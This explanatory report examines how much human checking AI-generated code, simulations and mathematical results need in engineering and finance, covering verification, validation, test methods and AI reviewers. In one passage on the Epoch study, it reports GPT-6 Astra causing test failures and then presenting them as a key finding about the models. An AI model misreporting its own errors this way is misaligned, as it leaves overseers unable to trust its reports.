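# How much human checking AI-generated code and mathematical solutions need in engineering and finance

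## What it means to say that people must check AI results

AI systems write a large share of the code that engineers and financial firms use, and they also produce calculations and mathematical proofs. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text or code on request. Some of their output is wrong, and people often respond that humans must oversee it. The amount and kind of checking needed depend on the result and on how much harm a mistake would do.

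Suppose a property company wants to sell a lease that brings in €100,000 of rent a year for ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less than money now, so an analyst asks an AI system for a short program that calculates what the rent is worth today at an interest rate of 5%. The program prints €772,173. That looks about right because it is below the €1,000,000 that the payments add up to, but not absurdly far below. Someone now has to decide whether to put the number in an offer.

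The number is wrong because the program discounts each payment as though it came on the last day of the year, but the tenant pays on the first. With the right dates the value is €810,782, so the company would ask for nearly €39,000 too little. This is a silent error, meaning that the program still runs and its output looks plausible.

A specification states what a program, calculation or proof is supposed to do or show. In this example, it is to value ten payments of €100,000, each made at the start of a year, at a discount rate of 5%. Verification means checking that a result correctly solves the problem as stated, and it would reveal the wrong dates. Validation means checking that the stated problem is the right one for the real situation. If the tenant may leave after five years, a program that prints €810,782 passes verification but still misleads the seller, because only the first five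 payments are certain and they are worth €454,595. Testing the program against its specification won't reveal this error, so a person or a system has to check the specification against the lease.

The analyst could verify the figure against an oracle, which is any trusted source of the right answer, such as a printed table of discount factors or a pricing system the firm already trusts. An independent check does not share the assumptions, code or reasoning of the result it tests. For example, a colleague could read the lease and redo the sum in a spreadsheet. A test that the same AI system writes may not be independent, because if the test also puts the payments at the end of the year, the program passes. Sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for using the result.

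Silent errors are common in AI-generated engineering simulations. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source platform for solving the equations of physics, and compared the resulting input files with expert-written ones. For three models, 41–60% of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. The share was 68% for the newer GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Both of these models had a single attempt with extended reasoning switched off, so their figures may well overstate the error rate under better settings. The results still show that a successful run is weak evidence that a simulation solves the requested problem. The researchers also had to correct 38 terms in 34 of the expert files they used for comparison.

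### Three claims in one sentence

"Human oversight is necessary" can mean that a person must read every output, which for the lease means going through the program line by line. It can also mean that a person must settle what was asked and judge the evidence that the answer is right. For the lease, that person would read the contract, establish the payment dates and decide whether agreement with a table is enough evidence. Or it can mean that a person must take responsibility for the result, in this case by putting their name on the offer. A company can do any one of these without the other two, and evidence that it needs one doesn't show that it needs the others.

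To show that a person must read everything, a study would have to show that human readers find enough errors missed by quicker checks to justify the time. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) counts 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models in four programming languages, and concludes that current models cannot reliably produce secure, correct code without human oversight. But a compilation error stops a program from being built, and a runtime error interrupts it as it runs, so the computer reports the first kind during the build and the second when an input triggers it. The study does not cover silent errors, where a program runs but gives an incorrect output. Its count is therefore a good reason to run code before relying on it, but only weak evidence that a person must read it.

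*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with code in regulated fields, argues that reviewing every AI output at traditional speed uses up all the time the AI saved. But a firm that reviews nothing has no evidence of the oversight its regulators expect. The paper proposes matching the level of oversight to the code's regulatory context, much as the car industry distinguishes levels of driving automation.

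The claim that a person must settle what was asked has better support. In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that proves whether a program meets a formal specification. The model produced a verified program in at least one of five runs for 86% of 132 problems when it was given the specification, but managed only 29% when it was given just a plain-language description and the outline of each function. Because the model sometimes misread the intent or simplified the conditions that the program had to meet, the team could not rely on the verifier alone and also tested whether the model's specification was at least as strong as a reference version. The support is somewhat weaker than the drop suggests, since this strict comparison accounts for part of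 it and the model is now old.

Song and colleagues found a related problem with newer models. They built a tool that compares a simulation file with a specification and reports the differences, then let each model repair its own file once. When the specification was the model's own reading of the request, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna did worse with the report than with a plain instruction to check their own work. The models edited correct code to match a wrong specification. As the researchers corrected the specification in steps, all three came to do better with the report. An automatic check can be only as good as the statement it checks against. Human experts supplied the correct statements in both experiments, but neither experiment shows that a person has to write them, because neither tested whether a second AI system could.

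One case in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) comes closer to evidence about people. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it carry out a task over many steps, wrote simulation code from a published paper. That paper had left a term out of an equation, and the agent reproduced the omission. Automated checks alone did not reveal it, but critical human review and extensive testing did. *Bridging the Gap* concludes that independent human review is essential because people can reason beyond the source document. This is a single case, and testing also helped reveal the error, but it is relevant because the code matched its source and the source was wrong.

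People can judge evidence without reading much code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes the checking users do now as tedious and manual, and proposes that coding systems give users material suited to the task. This could be a page on how a data-processing program treats missing values, or a screenshot of a website.

The reasons for making a person responsible for AI results are different again. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a set of rules for contributors to the core of the Linux operating system, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution. Contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and under the rules only humans can legally do so. The human submitter must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Review and responsibility are separate duties, since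 signing the code does not find errors in it. If AI systems stopped making mistakes, most of the reason for review would disappear, but the legal certification would still need a person.

### Where the claim came from, and what has changed

Much of the early evidence comes from evaluations of ChatGPT between 2023 and 2025. Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 on 40 problems from a college course in engineering physics. It solved 62.5% of the well-specified problems, which supplied all the necessary data, and 8.3% of the under-specified ones, which resembled real situations and lacked some of the data. When it failed, it had modelled the physical situation wrongly, made poor assumptions about the missing data, or miscalculated. Redoing the arithmetic would expose only the miscalculations.

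*Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (Garousi, 2025) collects error rates from sources up to March 2025. The table gives some of the rates most relevant to engineering, finance and programming.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting certification exams | about 47% wrong | about 15% wrong |
| An undergraduate economics exam | 69% | 27% |
| Engineering exams | 40–50% (mechanical) | about 25% (environmental) |
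| Python test problems | about 18% | about 12.5% |
| Programming questions from Stack Overflow | 52% | no figure |

Garousi concludes that reliance on such models "without human oversight remains risky". That was reasonable advice for the models of the time, particularly since users often rated wrong answers highly because they were fluent and confident. But the numbers are rough. Garousi obtains many of them by subtracting an exam score from 100, and even converts a grade of B to B− on a business-school exam into an error rate of 15–20%. The referencing is also unreliable, with one citation for engineering tests leading to a blog post about an economics midterm. The synthesis is best read as a record of what people were reporting in those years.

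An error rate, even an exact one, measures how often an AI system makes mistakes. It doesn't show who or what can find them, which is the main question. In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematician John D. Cook points out that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable to someone who has a way to identify the other 10%.

The old rates no longer describe the best models on well-specified tasks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right in a single run, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, until the experts found the errors in their own solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a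 test of very hard mathematics. Results for scientific code are lower. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi and Shor, 2026), the best model was right in 87.1% of single attempts.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the ordinary, open-ended work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the successors to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6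 Astra, met the employee standard.

So the divide Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 remains, at a much higher level. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), a study of programs for quantum problems, suggests that as models improve, the difficulty shifts from making code run to making it scientifically correct. Chandra and colleagues likewise think experts are still needed to choose problems and turn them into concrete calculations, though they base this on experience and say they cannot quantify it.

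### Why checking can cost less than solving

Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8051 is a prime number, and it answers "no". To check that answer alone, a person could divide 8051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one divides it evenly, which happens on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If the AI also gives the factors, 83 × 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. For a 16-digit number, the search can mean trying more than five million primes, but checking the factors still takes one multiplication, which a person can do on paper.

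A certificate is extra output that makes an answer easy to check. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes programs that produce a certificate with every answer. The user checks, by hand or with another program, that the certificate proves the answer correct for the given input. The user then doesn't have to trust the source of the answer, whether it was a careful mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

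However, a certificate proves only one claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that 8051 is not prime. If the specification had asked for the prime factors of 8051, the user would also have to confirm that 83 and 97 are prime, which takes a few small divisions.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It can check proofs about mathematics or software, so a person can accept an AI-written proof without following its reasoning. Chandra and colleagues list, among recent AI results, a Lean proof that the AI system Aristotle wrote for one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. Cook considers it far more likely that someone has proved the wrong statement than that the proof assistant has accepted a false proof. He gives the example of collision-avoidance software he examined while working for Amazon's drone programme. Its formal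 guarantee applied only to objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The software passed verification but failed validation, because aircraft that flew that precisely would have little need for collision avoidance.

Many results have no certificate, so people must rely on weaker tests. A consistency check tests whether an answer has a property that every right answer must have, such as the money going into a transaction equaling the money coming out. Wrong answers can also pass. For example, the lease must be worth less than the total of its payments, and both €772,173 and €810,782 meet that condition.

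Simulations are similarly hard to check. When the solver finishes, it has solved some system of equations, but the user still does not know whether it was the intended one. The tool that Song and colleagues built partly addresses this by reading the equations from the input file without running the simulation. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate changes to the physics and accepted none of the remaining 27. It does not assess whether the simulation divides space finely enough or how large the numerical error is. Forecasts are even harder to check. If a bank asks for next year's loan losses, it will not know the actual losses until next year, after it has acted. Until then, it can test the method on past years and question the assumptions, but neither will prove the forecast correct.

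Who can check an AI result depends on the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing an AI system takes less effort than doing the work only when the result is easy to check. For loosely defined modelling problems and research-level arguments, the checker needs the full competence required to do the work. Anyone who can multiply can check 83 × 97, but a reviewer questioning a forecast of loan losses has to know which assumptions went into it and what would make them fail, which is most of the knowledge needed to build one.

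## Kinds of error, and the automatic checks that reveal them

Anyone choosing a check needs to know which errors it could reveal. A single comparison with a table of discount factors would expose the wrong payment dates in the lease program, but no test of the program's arithmetic would reveal the tenant's right to leave after five years. The table below lists nine kinds of error and the easiest check likely to find each. Static analysis means using one program to inspect another's code without running it.

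| Kind of error | Example | Cheapest check likely to find it | Does it take someone who knows the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or missing requirement | Valuing ten years of rent when the tenant may leave after five | Compare the acceptance criteria with the contract, drawing or request | **Yes** |
| Wrong method | Using a formula for slender beams on a short, thick one | A known answer for a case where the two methods differ | **Yes**, unless the specification names the method |
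| Coding slip | A loop that stops one payment early | Compile and run the code, then compare with a known answer | No |
| Numerical error | Subtracting two huge, nearly equal numbers | Repeat with higher precision or finer steps | No, once someone has set the tolerance |
| Wrong unit or data | A monthly interest rate entered as a yearly one | Unit and range checks, then trace each input to its source | **Yes** for plausible data that are the wrong data |
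| Untested edge case | A lease formula that divides by the interest rate, at a rate of zero | Random inputs and boundary values | Only to decide what should happen there |
| Invented function or source | A call to a library function that does not exist | Compile and run the code, or look up the source | No |
| Security flaw | A database query that includes whatever the user typed | Static analysis | **Yes** for rules about who may see what |
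| Waste of computing resources | Reloading the whole price file for every trade | Time the program on larger and larger inputs | No, once someone has set a limit |

In the rows marked "yes", a program can meet its specification exactly and still be wrong. For example, last year's rents have the right format and plausible values, so they pass range checks. Only someone who knows which year the valuation is for will notice the error.

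### How often each kind occurs

Researchers sort errors in different ways. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that many bugs fit several categories at once, and warns that comparisons between studies can mislead. Most of the percentages here are shares of the failures in one study, so they don't give the chance that a new piece of code contains the error.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the broadest recent count. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests for changes to real Python projects, and ran hidden tests after each request. An AI judge then sorted the 4,787 failed requests. It attributed 28% to changes that broke something that had worked before, 14% to parts of the request that the agent left out, 11% to wrong logic and 7% to new code that the rest of the program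 never reached. It flagged the hidden test as the possible cause in another third, but a second AI judge reran the doubtful cases and attributed fewer than half of them to the test. These shares are rough, since two AI judges that labelled the same failures in an earlier round agreed on only 55% of them. Still, breakage was the most common failure for nine of the ten agents, and the broken feature was usually one that the same agent had built for an earlier request. Rerunning every old test after each change is an easy way to catch such breakage.

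Misread requirements seem to be rarer than other misunderstandings, but they cause many failures. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the statements agents made while working on 188 code changes that later failed their tests, and traced 127 of the failures to at least one decisive false statement. Of these decisive statements, 33.5% concerned what the task required, although agents were wrong about requirements less often than about anything else. Most of the others concerned how the existing code worked or how the fix would work.

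Agents also leave things out. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, found that 77.1% of 8,440 failures were omissions of something an instruction required. Omissions made up such a large share mainly because most of the instructions required an action. Agents broke those about as often (23.8% of the time) as instructions that forbade or limited something (20.8%). Omissions are harder for a person reading the code to notice because there is no faulty line to look at.

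The share of failures that a compiler would catch varies widely. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) sorted 263 failures. In 26.2% of them the program did not build or run, in 26.6% it behaved differently from the request, and in 21.7% the new feature did not reach the part of the program that users see. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test on the software that companies use for accounts, stock and orders, only 5.7% of failures were build failures. In 44.3%, the agent changed the right part of the code but made the wrong fix, such as an incorrect condition or calculation. A firm that checks only that such code builds would miss nearly all of the failures in *BC-Bench*.

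Invented functions are among the easiest errors to catch, because the compiler rejects them. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, calls to undefined functions made up from 1.4% (in Rust) to 16.8% (in C) of compilation errors. In C++, the most common compilation error was omitting a standard library. The newest model in the study, GPT-oss:120b, made this error once, while the other six each made it between 198 and 1,331 times.

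Invented data are much harder to notice. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) tested three small models on 450 scripts for construction safety, written from simulated requests by safety managers, foremen and workers. Some requests left out a necessary value, such as the length of the safety line in a calculation of how much clear space a falling worker needs. The models were more likely to make up missing values when the request was informal and vague. About 85% of the scripts ran, and an AI judge found that about 45% of those gave wrong results. Newer models would probably do better, but with any model the user can ask for a list of every fixed number in the program with its source, and reject any number that has none.

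Edge cases account for many of the errors that matter to users. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. About 18% involved incomplete input handling, such as a missing branch for a kind of input that the program was meant to support. Only 8% of the bugs that AI agents reported in the same projects were of this kind. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. The maintainers' bugs were not limited to AI-written code, so they show what users run into rather than what AI systems get wrong.

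In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran static analysis on nearly 800,000 pairs of human and AI functions. The AI code, mostly from older models, had more security warnings than the human code in Python and Java, but fewer serious memory-safety warnings in C. When they tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, about a third of its answers drew a security warning. That overstates the usual rate because the researchers picked tasks that tend to cause problems, and a warning doesn't prove there is a flaw. Ordinary tests are still no substitute for this analysis. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) documents repairs by AI agents that passed both the tests and a review by another AI but left a security flaw in place or added a new one.

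Giving a model a programming tool changes the errors it makes in mathematics. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on competition problems with and without such a tool. The tool raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the remaining mistakes shifted from arithmetic towards logic and unsupported assumptions. For example, a model might try many values by computer and then assume the result holds for all values. Checking the final answer does not reveal this kind of error, because the answer may well be right.

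None of these studies gives a separate rate for wrong units or wasted computing time, so the place of these errors in the table is based on how they arise rather than how often they occur.

### Checks to run before anyone reads the code

A small example shows what each automatic check can and cannot do. Suppose an AI system writes a function to calculate the sample variance, which measures how widely values sampled from a larger group spread around their mean. The function should add up the squared differences between each value and the mean, then divide by n − 1, where n is the number of values. Instead, it divides by n. This gives too small an answer on average, because the mean is calculated from the same values and so lies closer to them than the larger group's mean does. For 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9, the mean is 5 and the squared differences add up to 32, so the function returns 32/8,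 or 4, when the sample variance is 32/7, or about 4.571.

Before looking at any output, someone should write acceptance criteria, the conditions a result must meet before anyone uses it. A person who has already seen the answer of 4 may find it reasonable and set the criteria to fit. Here the criteria could be that the function treats the values as a sample, gives an answer within 0.001 of the correct one, and rejects a list of fewer than two values. The tolerance matters because dividing by n makes the answer 12.5% too low for eight values but only 0.1% too low for a thousand, so the faulty function would pass a test on a thousand values with a tolerance of 1%.

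The word "sample" matters even more. If the values are the ages of all eight pumps in a plant, and an engineer only wants to describe those pumps, then 4 is the right answer. Testing the function cannot show whether the values are a sample or the full set, so someone who knows where they come from has to write that line of the criteria.

The next step is to compare the output with known answers from a hand calculation, a textbook, or a special case simple enough to solve exactly. One comparison with 4.571 exposes the faulty function. But a known answer tests the code only on that input. Another formula for the variance adds up the squares of the values, subtracts n times the square of the mean, and divides by n − 1. On the eight values this gives (232 − 200)/7, or 4.571, so it passes. If someone adds a billion to every value, the true variance stays the same, but the formula now subtracts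 two numbers of about 8 × 10¹⁸. Standard 64-bit computer numbers of that size are 1,024 apart, so the difference cannot be 32, the correct value. The comparison with 4.571 does not reveal this numerical error.

Often no correct answer is known, as with the stresses in a bridge of a new design. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes this as the oracle problem, the difficulty of telling correct runs of a program from incorrect ones. A partial solution is to test a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the outputs for related inputs. The tester then doesn't need to know what either output should be. For instance, adding the same number to every value should leave the variance unchanged, and multiplying every value by 3 should multiply the variance by 9. The tester can also check a simpler property, that the variance is never negative.

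The next table applies these tests to three faulty functions. The third uses the sum of squares as described above.

| Test on the eight values | Divides by n | Always returns 0 | Sum-of-squares formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Adding a billion to each value changes nothing | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |
| Multiplying each value by 3 multiplies the result by 9 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
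| The result is 4.571 | **Fails** | **Fails** | Passes |

For eight values, dividing by n gives 7/8 of the correct answer. The first three tests can't detect this error because any fixed multiple of the variance passes them, and so does a function that always returns 0. Entering every value twice would reveal it, because the sample variance should fall from 4.571 to 4.267 (64/15), whereas the faulty function returns 4 both times. But to expect that fall, the tester must already know about the n − 1.

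A relation can also be false, in which case it flags correct programs as faulty. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the lasting weakness of the method, since testers often guess their relations. It argues that optimisation, the search for the best plan under given limits, is a rare exception because its theory supplies relations that must hold. For example, if a program finds the cheapest delivery plan, allowing it to use one more lorry can't raise the cost of that plan, so a higher cost would prove that something is wrong. AI systems can propose relations too, but the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that these are often false or trivial, such as a rule that the function returns a value of the right type.

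Random-input testing runs a program on thousands of generated inputs and looks for crashes or broken rules. It could give the variance function a list with a single value. The criteria require the function to reject such a list, but the faulty version returns 0. The tester could also draw many samples of eight values from a population whose variance is 1. The correct function's results would average about 1, and the faulty version's about 0.875.

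Random inputs and hand-picked examples find somewhat different bugs. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had an AI system write tests of both kinds. Each kind found 68.75% of the bugs and together they found 81.25%, so each kind added 12.5 percentage points to what the other found. Those percentages match 11 and 13 out of 16, which suggests a very small sample. Random inputs also tend to miss rare special cases. A random date is 29 February about one time in 1,461, so a test that tries a thousand random dates has a roughly even chance of missing it. Testers should add such dates by hand, along with zeros, empty lists and the largest permitted values.

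Static analysis needs no test inputs, so it can find flaws in parts of a program that no test has run. The analyser searches the code for known patterns of error, such as a variable used before it has a value, or text from a user that goes straight into a database query. It does not flag the variance function, because dividing by n is valid code. Some of its warnings will be false alarms, and someone has to sort them from the real ones.

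The last of these checks compares the program with a second implementation, ideally one that uses a different method. For example, the sample variance also equals half the average squared difference over all pairs of values. The eight values form 28 pairs, so this method gives 256/28/2, or 4.571, which exposes the fault. Comparing the faulty function with the Python library NumPy would miss the fault, because NumPy divides by n by default and would also return 4. Another Python library, pandas, divides by n − 1 by default and would reveal it.

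Two programs can also agree because both are based on the same misreading of the requirement. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), many agents calculated the circle through three points when the requirement was for the smallest circle containing them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the first circle has a radius of 2.5 and the second a radius of 2. Running the same agent again may not help, since *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that an agent tends to produce nearly the same wrong fix each time.

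These checks are most useful if they run after every change, before anyone builds on the result. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains of 20 requests. Once a chain contained an unnoticed mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. Telling the agent only that verification had failed, and allowing it one repair, raised the share of completed chains to 59%. In a trial with two of the models, wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten lowered that share by at most 2 percentage points, so the check doesn't have to be perfect. Each run of the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent, not counting the work of writing them.

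### Planting faults to measure the tests

Passing tests is weak evidence that a program is correct if a faulty program would pass them too. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but they tested what they had written rather than the requested behavior. Submissions that followed a successful test run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

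Coverage, a common measure of testing, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It would not reveal the error in the variance function, because almost any test runs every line of it. The three tests that the function passed have 100% coverage.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests find faults. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as turning a plus into a minus or n − 1 into n, and runs the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the fault. The tool repeats this with many changes, and the share of faults caught is the mutation score. On a correct variance function, the tests for non-negativity, shifting and scaling would miss the change from n − 1 to n. This miss would show the tester which known-answer test to add.

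Suppose a tool plants 20 faults and the tests catch 16. The estimated detection rate, the probability that the tests find an error that is present, is 16/20, or 0.8. With only 20 faults, this estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) runs from about 0.58 to 0.92, so the tests may miss as few as one fault in twelve or as many as two in five. Catching 160 out of 200 would narrow the interval to between 0.74 and 0.85.

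The tester should also look at the four faults that got through, because some changes to the code don't affect its results. For example, squaring the mean minus the value gives the same result as squaring the value minus the mean, so no test could catch that change. If one of the four is like this, the tester should leave it out, which makes the score 16/19, or 0.84.

Tests written by AI systems do rather poorly on this measure. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write complete sets of tests for 165 applications from detailed specifications, then planted an average of 74 faults in each application. Claude Opus 5's tests caught 55.5% of the faults, GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, and those of the other four models each caught less than 40%. Misunderstood specifications don't explain these results, since the programs that the best two agents wrote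 from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests.

The agents' tests often left out the combination of inputs that would reveal a fault. In one application, a command had to accept several files and the planted fault made it ignore the second, so a test with one file could not reveal the fault. The researchers designed each fault to break a single requirement, and in 73% of cases only one reference test caught it, so the scores would probably be higher for cruder faults.

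AI-written tests can also miss faults because their expected answers are wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, ran AI-written tests on faulty programs written by five smaller models, keeping only the hardest fault to expose for each task. In about a third of cases (32–39%), the tests used an input on which the faulty program gave a wrong result. But they reported an error in only 1–2% of cases, because the expected answers were also wrong. A model that sees faulty code while writing a test tends to base the expected answer on what the code does. If it ran the faulty variance function, it might write that the answer should be 4. Hiding the code and writing the expected answers from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

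A mutation score is also an imperfect guide to how well tests catch real errors. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites earlier research in which the score was a useful proxy for finding real faults, but *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) points to a study in which the link weakened sharply once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. Hamidi and colleagues also found that planted faults did not behave like the mistakes AI systems make. This is plausible because the usual tools alter existing code, whereas AI systems often omit something the task required. Tests that score 0.8 on planted faults may therefore catch less than 80% of the errors in AI-written code.

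The method also takes the current program as its starting point, even if that program is wrong. Suppose a tester runs the faulty variance function, sees 4, and records it as the expected answer. Tests built on that answer could catch all 20 planted faults and earn a perfect score, yet they would reject the correction, dividing by n − 1, as a fault.

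## When another AI can do the checking

A reviewer can compare a program with the request and notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. That used to take a person, but a second AI system can now do it too.

One reason to replace a human reviewer with an AI is cost. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an AI grader that OpenAI built to mark attempts at reproducing published research. Human experts typically spend dozens of hours on one paper, at a cost of thousands of dollars. The AI grader cost $66 a paper and matched human judgement with 83% accuracy, using o3-mini, a model now long out of date. An AI reviewer also doesn't get tired, so it can read every line of the fiftieth code change of the day, when a person would probably skim. AI systems sometimes find errors that people overlooked, as GPT-6 Astra did in the physicists' solutions for *TheoPhysEval*.

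The argument against using a second AI as the checker is that it may make the same mistakes as the first. Language models learn from much of the same text, so two models can misread a request in the same way. If the AI that wrote the lease program treated rent as paid at the end of each year because textbook examples usually do, another AI may not flag it. A model may also favour its own work. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it.

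### What AI reviewers find, and what they flag by mistake

AI reviewers rarely accept faulty code when programs are short and the requirements are clear. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged Python and Java functions against written requirements and accepted only about 1% of the faulty ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, 93.1% of the fixes for faulty functions passed the task's tests.

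With corrected labels, the models' false-alarm rate was 3.7% when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. The original labels had put these rates at 10.6% and 16.0%, but many of the supposedly correct functions that the models rejected were faulty. In one round of checking, Farrag found 39 defects that the benchmark's tests had missed, and the AI reviewers had already named 29 of them. These figures may make the reviewers look better than they are, because Farrag looked mainly at functions that at least one of them had rejected. Defects that all six missed could remain among the functions labelled correct.

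Farrag repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), in which five older models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. Under the same scoring, Farrag's models rejected 20.3%. Incorrect labels were part of the original problem, because the released checking code for one set of tasks never ran its tests and so passed 252 faulty programs.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a team submits 100 functions and 10 are faulty. An AI reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 3.7% flags nearly all 10, plus about three correct ones. If only one of the 100 is faulty, it flags that one and about four correct ones, so roughly four in five alarms are false. Letting the AI repair whatever it flags would be unwise, because when Farrag's reviewers edited functions in which nobody had found a defect, 35 of 121 edits failed the tests or did not run.

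The rates also vary a lot between models. On the same functions, before the final label correction, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct ones and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%. Farrag cites a similar spread for hardware designs, where twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, although all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

AI reviewers detect a much smaller share of defects in changes to real software. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 changes that had each introduced a known defect into one of 11 open-source Python projects. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would think it was doing well. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), false alarms were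 the main weakness, and for several review tools fewer than one comment in ten pointed to a real problem.

The projects had already accepted all 174 changes, so people had missed the defects in them, and the best AI systems found a third of those defects. Defects that people missed are unusually hard to find, and the models tested were older, so current AI reviewers would probably find a larger share of ordinary errors. The figures are approximate because AI judges decided whether a comment had identified the defect. One of those judges agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.7% of the comments they labelled.

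A short function with a full written requirement gives the reviewer everything it needs. A change to a large project may break code in a file the reviewer never opens, or contradict a decision nobody wrote down. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 99% and a third. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide which changes a project accepts.

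### The arithmetic of shared errors

Adding a second checker helps only with the errors that the first one misses. Suppose the first checker misses a share p₁ of the errors and the second misses a share p₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for the share that both miss:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

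Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

If each checker misses 20% of the errors and their misses are independent, 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula adds 8 percentage points (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4), so 12% get past both. The table shows how quickly the second checker's benefit shrinks as the correlation rises.

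| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Halving the correlation to 0.25 would cut the 12% to 8%. So would keeping the correlation at 0.5 and using a second checker that misses 10% of errors instead of 20%. A more accurate checker can therefore help as much as a more independent one.

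Two checkers can miss the same errors even without a common source, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half the errors are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%, so each checker misses 20% overall. Even if they work separately, both will miss 6.25% of the errors, rather than the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Nearly all of the errors both miss are hard ones.

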